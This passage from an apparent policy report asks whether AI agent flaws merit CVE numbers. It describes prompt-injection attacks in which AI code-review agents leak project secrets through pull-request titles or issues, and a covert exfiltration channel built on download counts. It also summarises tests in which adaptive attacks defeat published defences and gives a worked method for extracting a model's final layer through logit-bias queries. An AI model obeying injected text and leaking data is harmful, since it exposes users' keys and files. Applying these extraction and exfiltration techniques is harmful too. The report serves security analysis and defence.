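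After publication the right is much weaker. A CNA loses it by refusing, by announcing in advance that it won't assign, or by not answering for 72 hours. A Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign a number. Under these rules, the three companies could have delayed a number for about six days after someone requested one. But the process requires a request, and Guan's post doesn't mention one. A researcher who has already been paid and has published the work may see little point in starting a dispute.

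Suppliers also influence whether something counts as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree. The rules have no equivalent for a supplier that finds no vulnerability, so suppliers don't have a veto. If anything, the rule counts against Anthropic, which rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty for it. A bounty isn't formally a determination under the CVE rules, but a severity score of 9.4 is hard to interpret as describing anything other than a vulnerability.

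GitHub's explanation doesn't fit the rules well either. The rules have no exception for limitations that the supplier already knows about or can't yet fix. GitHub could fairly say that its token scanner falls under the exclusion for imperfect detectors. But its environment filter removed secrets from one process and left the same secrets readable in another. That looks like a vulnerability in how GitHub implemented a defence, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

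Guan presents the findings as one pattern across three suppliers. But CNAs should give each product its own CVE number when several have similar flaws but don't share the vulnerable code, so this attack would probably have needed three.

### Was the action supposed to resist?

Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In the documentation for *Claude Code Security Review*, Anthropic now gives a similar warning and advises people to use the action only on trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer to approve jobs from outside contributors. On this view, a project that runs the action on a stranger's pull request has ignored the product's security policy, and the result isn't a flaw in the product. Django's team reasons similarly when it makes developers responsible for what they pass to `extra()`.

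The timing weakens this defence. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025 and, according to Lyons, Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation in November. People who installed the action before then may not have seen any such warning.

A security policy can also be implicit, so it matters how Anthropic presented the product. The example configuration in its documentation runs the action on pull requests in general and gives it a Claude key. *Anthropic Adds Automated Security Reviews to Claude Code* describes the action as analysing every pull request when it opens. But the examples in Anthropic's launch post, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, come from the company's own engineering work, where contributors were presumably trusted. A maintainer could have concluded that the action was meant for any pull request or only for trusted ones. Still, people most want a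 security reviewer for code they don't trust, and few would expect it to publish their keys because of a pull request's title.

Anthropic also made stronger claims for Claude Code, the program that the action runs. Its 2025 documentation listed several safeguards against prompt injection, starting with a requirement that sensitive operations get explicit approval. That safeguard only works if someone is there to give approval, and usually nobody is watching an automated job.

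The argument about policy may be unnecessary. The leaked keys satisfy the first part of the CVE definition, which covers harm to confidentiality. CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially when the settings allow direct exploitation or lead to surprising behaviour. The action's defaults gave Claude unrestricted tools and every secret in the job. CNAs may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, but Anthropic added its warning after the report, so the exception hardly applies.

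Anthropic's best argument is probably that GitHub, by default, withholds secrets from jobs triggered from forks. CNAs shouldn't count a well-documented change to default settings as a vulnerability when an authorised user made it, and a maintainer who gives secrets to those jobs has made such a change. The attack by a complete stranger could therefore fall outside the CVE definition. This argument doesn't help Google or GitHub, because the researchers reached their agents through issues.

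So the case for a CVE number is somewhat weaker for Claude than for the other two, even though Anthropic rated its flaw critical. All three still seem to deserve one under the rule that CNAs should lean towards assigning a number in doubtful cases.

### What users of older versions could not learn

A project can follow the latest version of a GitHub action or pin a particular version, often to protect itself against a bad update. Anthropic's example configuration follows the latest version, so people who copied it would have received the change automatically, but users who had pinned an earlier version wouldn't have. Guan told Lyons that some of those users were definitely still on a vulnerable version. "If they don't publish an advisory, those users may never know they are vulnerable", Guan said.

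The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE number, and that security teams have no document to track. The code change was public, but users would have had to find it in the project's history and understand why it mattered. For about five months after Anthropic paid the bounty, users pinned to an older version had no notice that their keys might have leaked, that they should replace them, or that the old job logs were worth checking. The logs were particularly important because an attacker could delete the visible comment.

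A conventional record might still have misled users. It would normally have listed the version with Anthropic's change as fixed, but Guan says that another common command achieves the same result as the one Anthropic blocked. Users who updated might have wrongly believed they were safe. A more useful record would have listed all versions as affected and recommended that a maintainer approve outside contributions first.

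Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so its users had no old version to replace. They still had a risk to assess, as companies did after EchoLeak. Guan advises them to look for hidden comments in issues already assigned to Copilot.

### Two later flaws that got numbers

In June 2026, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each received a CVE record for a different flaw. Both flaws were much easier to describe as ordinary software errors than Comment and Control was.

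Claude Code's WebFetch tool retrieves web pages and normally asks the user before visiting a new site. Anthropic had approved Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in advance for every user. That approval covered every page on the site, including files that an attacker had uploaded. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker who could get text into Claude's context window could tell Claude which files to fetch, then read stolen data from the pattern of downloads. The CVE Program's record, *Claude Code* (2026), lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163. GitHub assigned the number, CVE-2026-54316.

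Like Comment and Control, this attack depends on prompt injection. But in the record, the injection is a precondition and the flaw is in the list of approved sites. The record's three weakness types are an overly permissive list of allowed inputs, exposure of sensitive information and a covert storage channel. CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection, isn't among them. Anthropic could narrow the approval in a new version without making Claude any better at resisting hostile text.

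The advisory was out by 17 June, the date in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), and the CVE record followed on 23 June. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* repeats the advisory's statement that people with automatic updates already had the fix and everyone else should install the latest version. Users who had pinned a version of Claude Code Security Review never got such a notice. As with EchoLeak, the scores differ. GitHub gave the flaw 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, while Intruder also lists a 9.1 under CVSS 3.1. The higher score is based on serious damage to integrity, which GitHub's score does not include.

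An attacker could exploit the Gemini flaw, CVE-2026-12537, without the language model making a mistake. When Gemini CLI ran in an automated job, it trusted the project's folder and loaded settings from a file inside it. According to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), an attacker could use a malicious settings file to run code on the host machine before the program started its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. Google fixed this in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action that runs it.

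After the update, users have to mark a folder as trusted before Gemini CLI will load that folder's settings in an automated job. Mondoo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, a copy of Google's advisory, warns that jobs relying on the old behaviour will stop loading those settings until someone changes the jobs. This is a real burden for users, but anyone can test the fix, whereas nobody can be sure what an extra instruction in a prompt will prevent.

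Even this flaw had an advisory for 61 days before it had a CVE record. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, but Google reserved the CVE number only on 17 June and published the record a week later. The advisory's title also covers a way around Gemini's list of permitted tools. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the whole advisory under CVE-2026-12537, although the CVE description mentions only the settings file. If Google could fix the two problems separately, they should arguably have had separate CVE numbers.

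| | Claude Code Security Review | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack need prompt injection? | Yes | Yes, as a precondition | No |
| What did the supplier change? | Blocked one command | Closed the gap in the approved sites | Required explicit trust in a folder |
| Does the change close the reported route? | Doubtful, according to Guan | Yes, according to the record | Yes, according to the record |
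| Could users look up affected versions? | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic could have described Comment and Control the same way as the later Claude Code flaw. The error would then be that the action ran a model on outsiders' text while giving it unrestricted tools and access to the project's secrets, and the fix would be to restrict both. Nobody would have had to decide whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability, but Anthropic would have had to commit to a larger change than blocking one command.

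### What 264 disclosure policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies in general treat such reports. They drew 264 companies, after removing duplicates, from nine lists of AI products by the research firm Gartner. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in the standard file many sites use for security contacts. For the companies that mentioned AI, they also collected older versions of the policies and tracked changes up to August 2025.

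The study found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36 percent. Some of these described their security practices, but 27 percent of all companies had neither a channel nor public security information. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that develop models, the share was 48 percent.

The study also gives the share of policies that accept each type of report, but these percentages are easy to misread. The 71 percent listed as "in scope" for prompt injection represents 10 of the 14 mentions the researchers found, or less than 4 percent of the 264 companies.

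| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded | Share of mentions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper gives 17 percent for hallucination in one place, which doesn't match its counts. With numbers this small, a single company changing its policy can shift a percentage considerably. A company whose policy doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept one under its general rules if the attack leaks data. When policies described a flaw by its effect, such as access to another customer's data, companies accepted it 91 percent of the time.

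Companies that excluded some AI reports gave several reasons. Eight wanted a more demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce it consistently. Four considered the risk low. One of them, GitHub, accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability, a position similar to its first answer to Guan.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had different rules for AI vulnerability reports in 2025. Piao and colleagues put all three among the nine "active supporters", which encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Anthropic actively sought reports about the safety of its models. Google accepted reports of model extraction, because a model's design and parameters are valuable intellectual property, but rejected jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session. It had a separate programme for abuse risks, which it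 assessed by impact and probability. Microsoft published its own severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study.

OpenAI took a narrower view, arguing that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It offered a separate channel for reporting them, without a reward. GitHub was in the same group as OpenAI, although its owner, Microsoft, was among the active supporters.

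Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less. But a bounty policy only determines which reports a company will accept and reward, and the company can pay without telling its users about the flaw. Anthropic and Google were both active supporters when Guan's reports arrived, and neither published an advisory. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, didn't mention AI in its policy, yet it had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code and published an advisory about it.

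## Can prompt injection be fixed? Tests of published defences

A supplier that accepts a report of prompt injection still has to decide what to repair. For SQL injection, developers already know to use parameterised queries, which send the query and the visitor's value separately. The database works out what the query will do before it uses the value, so no value can change what the query does. A developer can confirm the repair by reading the code.

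In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why language models have no fix like the one for SQL injection. One example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The developer thinks of the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model only continues a single run of text, so an order hidden in the CV to approve the candidate may work.

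David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI admitted something similar the same month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Neither statement is a proof. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions over anything in the data, mark outside text as untrusted or add a detector. If these methods made attacks rare enough, the lack of a complete fix might not matter much in practice.

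### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. But the defences' developers had usually tried a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget, whereas an attacker who knows about a defence will change the attack until it works.

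The researchers therefore wrote attacks for each defence. Their programs proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt, with no tight limit on computing power. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences by hand. The table shows the results for prompt injection.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
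|---|---|---|
| Mark or repeat the trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Train the model on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Check text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run a hidden test on the input | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

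Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the two defences in the first row, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The two jailbreak defences did no better against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 98 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers also compared people with their search program on a subset of scenarios. The program succeeded in 69 percent of them, and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

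The defences can't be ranked by these percentages, because the researchers tested each defence the way its original paper did. For StruQ, an attack only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, which is much easier than stealing the contents of a mailbox. The attackers also had advantages that a criminal might lack. Against the detectors, for example, the search program could see how confident the detector was in each verdict.

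Still, a determined attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it, as Aim did for three months with Copilot. David C suggests watching the logs for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need to refine an attack. That won't help if the attacker refines it on another account. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

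### What newer models achieve

Developers have improved their models considerably since those tests. Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions and sells security testing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its competitions, which the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several AI companies supported. In the competition, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed some of the time. The attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

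Attackers in the competition could read the conversation before writing their text, which real attackers could rarely do. In most scenarios they also had to keep the model's final answer from revealing the attack. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout, so the participants didn't run out of working attacks.

In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent. Anthropic had an interest in its own model comparing well. But OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published the same month, states that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests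 have become too easy to be informative. Both results can be true if the commonly used tests are easier than Gray Swan's.

The newest independent figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anyone can download Nvidia's open model and run it without the protections that a hosted service might add.

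The same model can get very different results in different tests, because success rates depend as much on the attacks and the set-up as on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5 percent of attempts in the public competition, but on 4.7 percent in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.5 percent on the benchmark Anthropic used for Opus 5. It failed on 7.03 percent of attempts as a coding agent facing an adaptive attacker, or 2.09 percent with extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

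### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 1 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker who can send an assistant one email can usually send a hundred, so even a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection.

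Attempts aren't really independent, and the Claude figures allow a check of how much this matters.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the danger each time, and by a lot at 100 attempts, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. If half the targets fail 2 percent of the time and the other half never fail, the average failure rate is 1 percent, but 100 attempts on a random target succeed only about 43 percent of the time. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast, although 63 percent is still a very high failure rate for something that guards a company's email.

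Published averages also rarely show whether any single attack works reliably, which matters for a CVE record. A success rate of 1 percent could mean that every attack works once in a hundred tries, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. In the second case, a finder has a reproducible flaw and could report it much as Nakkouch reported Django's.

When no attack succeeds, testers can still estimate an upper limit on the true success rate. A tester who sees no success in 300 independent attempts can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

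Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest in its headline that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.3 percent. The result is impressive, but a failure rate below that limit could still matter to a service with millions of users.

The limit also holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't show how the model will respond to a new kind of attack. Spotlighting's 1 percent attack success rate on fixed attacks was probably accurate, but a million more runs of the same attacks wouldn't have revealed the 95 percent success rate that an adaptive attacker achieved.

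### Reproducing a flaw that usually fails

A supplier's security team normally checks a report by following the finder's steps to see whether they work. If an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time, a team that tries it ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes, and can easily conclude in good faith that the flaw doesn't exist. It would need about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

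OpenAI (2026) has dealt with this by setting a minimum reproduction rate in a bug bounty it launched on 25 March 2026 for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The bounty covers outside text that takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, but the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That last condition is easier to meet for a coding error than for a model's general tendency to obey text.

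A minimum success rate keeps staff from spending days on reports based on one odd answer, but 50 percent is high. If an attacker sent 50 people an attack that works 5 percent of the time, it would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. The threshold is also hard to apply with only a few trials. If an attack works exactly half the time, a reviewer who makes five attempts is as likely to see two or fewer successes as three or more.

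The CVE Program sets no minimum success rate for attacks and asks only that a CNA have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability. A log that shows an assistant leaking a confidential file in three of 100 attempts seems to meet that standard, provided the finder records the model, the settings and the date. A supplier could reject such a report under its bounty programme and still have to assign a CVE number.

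### What "fixed" and "affected" would mean

Django's developers can check a fix by running a test once on the old version, where it should fail, and once on the new one, where it should pass. Testing a change to a model takes much more work. By the usual statistical formula, a tester who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in an attack's success rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would need about 4,700 attempts on each version. Even then, the attack would still succeed half as often as before, so it would be odd to call the change a fix.

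Training a model on more known attacks does not always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two attack programs against the same small model, then retrained one copy of it on each program's successful attacks. New attacks succeeded against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with at most 11 for the copy trained on 4,282.

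That test is small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups. The researchers think it contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks. They then rewarded the attack program for finding new techniques and trained the model to check that each action served the user's request. After that, standard attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks.

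A CVE record can list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown. None of these statuses can show that the failure rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Strictly, both models are affected, and so is every other model for which Gray Swan has found a successful attack. A record that listed them all would be correct but would give administrators no reason to prefer Opus 5. Marking Opus 5 as unaffected would be worse, because people would take that as an assurance of safety, which the tests can't support.

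The model's version isn't enough to identify what is affected. The safeguards around Opus 4.8 cut its failure rate as a coding agent by about 70 percent without changing the model. An application's developer could remove those safeguards, or connect a dangerous new tool, while the model's version stayed the same. A useful record would have to name the application, model, tools and default permissions, and give a date for any part that runs as a hosted service. The CVE rules permit most of this, but scanners mainly look for version numbers.

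### The exceptions for detectors and incomplete fixes

Under rule 4.1.6 of the CVE Program (4.1.7 in older versions), CNAs are not to treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detector or exploit mitigation as a vulnerability. A classifier that looks for hostile instructions, like PromptGuard, is one such detector. If every rewording that got past it received a CVE number, the catalogue would fill with entries nobody could act on.

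The rule makes an exception if the technique is "fundamentally ineffective". The case for applying that exception to these detectors isn't strong, because they still stop crude attacks even if an adaptive attack succeeds over 90 percent of the time. The case would be stronger if a supplier had sold the detector as a complete barrier, and David C warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

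A supplier would stretch the rule too far by arguing that, because a model's training to ignore hostile text is itself an imperfect mitigation, no prompt injection can be a vulnerability. In ordinary software, an operating system may make a memory error harder to exploit by placing data at unpredictable addresses. A way around that protection may not deserve a CVE number, but the underlying memory error still does. If an assistant sends a stranger the company's files, the detector's failure to catch the email isn't a vulnerability under the rule, but the rule doesn't settle whether the assistant should have been able to send the files.

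When a fix is incomplete, rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with its own number or keep using the old number. This flexibility works well when a developer overlooks one case and repairs it a week later. With a model, some insecurity always remains. Assigning a new number to each successful rewording of an attack would produce thousands of records for what may be a handful of tricks. If the CNA kept a single number, the record would stay open indefinitely while each new model made the vulnerability somewhat less serious.

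The rule that CNAs should use one number when in doubt helps somewhat. In practice, a CNA could assign the number to the attack route, such as an agent that reads strangers' text while holding secret keys, and treat new wordings that use the same route as the same flaw. A record is valid without a repaired version, so if the supplier only adds an instruction to the prompt, the record should still list the product as affected and describe the change as a mitigation.

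### Securing the system around the model

David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Even if nobody can stop the model from being confused, developers can use ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgement to limit what it can do.

The post takes a simple version of this from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its permissions should drop to that party's level. An agent that reads a stranger's pull request would then have no more access than the stranger, so Comment and Control could not have stolen any keys. But many useful products break this rule on purpose, because people want an assistant that reads mail from outsiders and also searches private files or sends replies.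 David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to keep more of the usefulness. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's and uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a colleague. CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

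1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before each tool call.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second recipient, because the model that writes the program never receives that instruction. This restores something close to the parameterised query, where the command is complete before the untrusted value arrives.

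*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted injections, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents that delegate work to each other on 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to describe every tool's output format in advance.

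In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Most of the reduction came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test it completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and got no measurable security benefit. But the attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general immunity. CaMeL's main appeal is that its protection shouldn't depend on which attacks were tested.

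The few attacks that still worked exposed a gap between agents. One agent could treat a web page as untrusted data and then include part of it in a request to a second agent, which read the whole request as a trusted instruction. The researchers proved that this can happen in any such group that handles untrusted data, given mild assumptions, even if CaMeL protects each member. Their extension sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped every attack, which with 949 attempts is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.4 percent by their calculation, and cost another 3.2 points of completed tasks. (One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL and is an author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, so these assessments aren't fully independent of each other.)

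CaMeL also protects only the channels that its software controls. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, without a tool call. A version of Copilot built on CaMeL would need a policy that treats displaying an external image as sending data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies, so the drop in completed tasks might be larger once a company adds the ones it needs.

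Such designs help the CVE Program because their failures look like ordinary software flaws. The gap between agents is caused by code, and developers can close it in a particular version and test the result. These designs also affect how many CVE numbers to assign. Under rule 4.2.14, when products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, each must have its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, one number must cover them all. CaMeL suggests that there is a reasonably secure way to build on a language model, though the resulting system completes fewer tasks. That favours separate records for products that give a model strangers' text, private data and unrestricted tools together.

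## Copying a model through its public interface

Model extraction harms the company that owns the model, whereas prompt injection mostly harms users, who lose data or keys. An attacker may need only a customer account to extract a model.

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal its weight file, which holds all its parameters, by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. Existing procedures handle this fairly well. A flaw in the server's software can get a CVE number like any other, and a bribe is an incident that needs no number. An attacker can also calculate parameters from the model's answers, but so far this gives precise values for only a small part of a large model. A third method is distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The second model behaves similarly but has different parameters. Calculation and distillation both use the same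 interface that paying customers use, so it is harder to say what the flaw is.

### Calculating a model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) calculated parameters of commercial language models from the models' answers. They report that nobody had done this before. The suppliers have since changed their interfaces, so the attack is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what an interface can reveal.

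A language model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Before it picks, it has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, which often goes with the model's overall size. The model's last layer is a matrix, **W**, with one row for each token. Multiplying **W** by the hidden vector **g** gives every token a score, or logit:

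logits = **W** × **g**

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. It computes a score for each token from the same 4,096 numbers, so the 32,000 scores can't all vary independently.

Here is a toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions. The second column is the secret matrix, and the headings show the secret hidden vector for each of three prompts.

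| Token | Row of **W** | Prompt 1, **g** = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, **g** = (3, −1) | Prompt 3, **g** = (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| never | (2, −1) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| often | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The score for "often" on prompt 1, for instance, is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

An attacker sees only the scores. The column for prompt 2 isn't a multiple of the column for prompt 1, so the model must have at least two hidden dimensions. The column for prompt 3 is the sum of the other two, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of them. The rank of a set of columns is the smallest number of them from which the rest can be built. Columns of five unrelated numbers would normally reach a rank of 5, but here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker concludes that the hidden dimension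 is 2.

The attacker can also recover nearly all the information in the matrix from the scores. The first two columns together equal **W** multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, which consists of the two hidden vectors. The attacker can't determine this 2 × 2 matrix, because different models can produce identical scores. For example, halving every number in **W** and doubling every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged.

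In a real model, rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others, so the researchers measured how much each additional dimension contributed and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 2,048 hidden dimensions, the drop came at 2,047. Their largest error was on GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 dimensions instead of 768. On closer study, the model turned out to use only 757.

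### From five scores to the whole vocabulary

The researchers knew of no commercial service that showed customers all the logits. OpenAI's interface gave only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which the model computes from the logits. But it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to keep the model from using a particular word.

The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. They knew how much bias they had added, so they could work out the original gap between each of the four scores and the top one. Repeating this with other tokens gave them the full list. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

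They tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding ada's hidden dimension took fewer than two million queries. The whole matrix of either GPT-3.5 model would have taken up to 400 million. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the matrices of the last three models. (Elsewhere the paper claims that the full attack worked on all five, which doesn't match its own table.)

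The last layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters, about 262 million of 65 billion (0.4 percent) in LLaMA 65B, the largest open model the researchers tested. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. By the end of that year, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), researchers had also extracted other isolated components, including the method a model uses to choose a token from its scores.

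### A disclosure without a CVE number

Carlini and colleagues followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They deleted the data they had extracted from OpenAI's models and, at OpenAI's request, withheld the two GPT-3.5 dimensions. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which presumably helped them reach the right teams.

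OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before publication, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper discusses several possible changes. A supplier could remove the bias option, but customers have legitimate uses for it. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack and keep some of those uses. The supplier could also refuse queries that both set a bias and ask for log-probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. OpenAI had already banned a similar combination in 2023.

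The researchers' account of the disclosure doesn't mention a CVE number, and neither company appears to have issued one. Yet the case resembles Django's more than EchoLeak does. The attack was reproducible, and the flaw was in a particular feature that the suppliers could change without retraining a model. The hidden dimension was also confidential, since OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold it.

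The paper provided reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and made it public, which is normally enough for a CVE number under the CVE Program's rules. Google's and OpenAI's interfaces presumably don't share code, so each would have needed its own number. The companies may have seen no use for one, since the only known loss was their own and customers had nothing to install and no risk to assess.

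### The distillation campaigns of 2026

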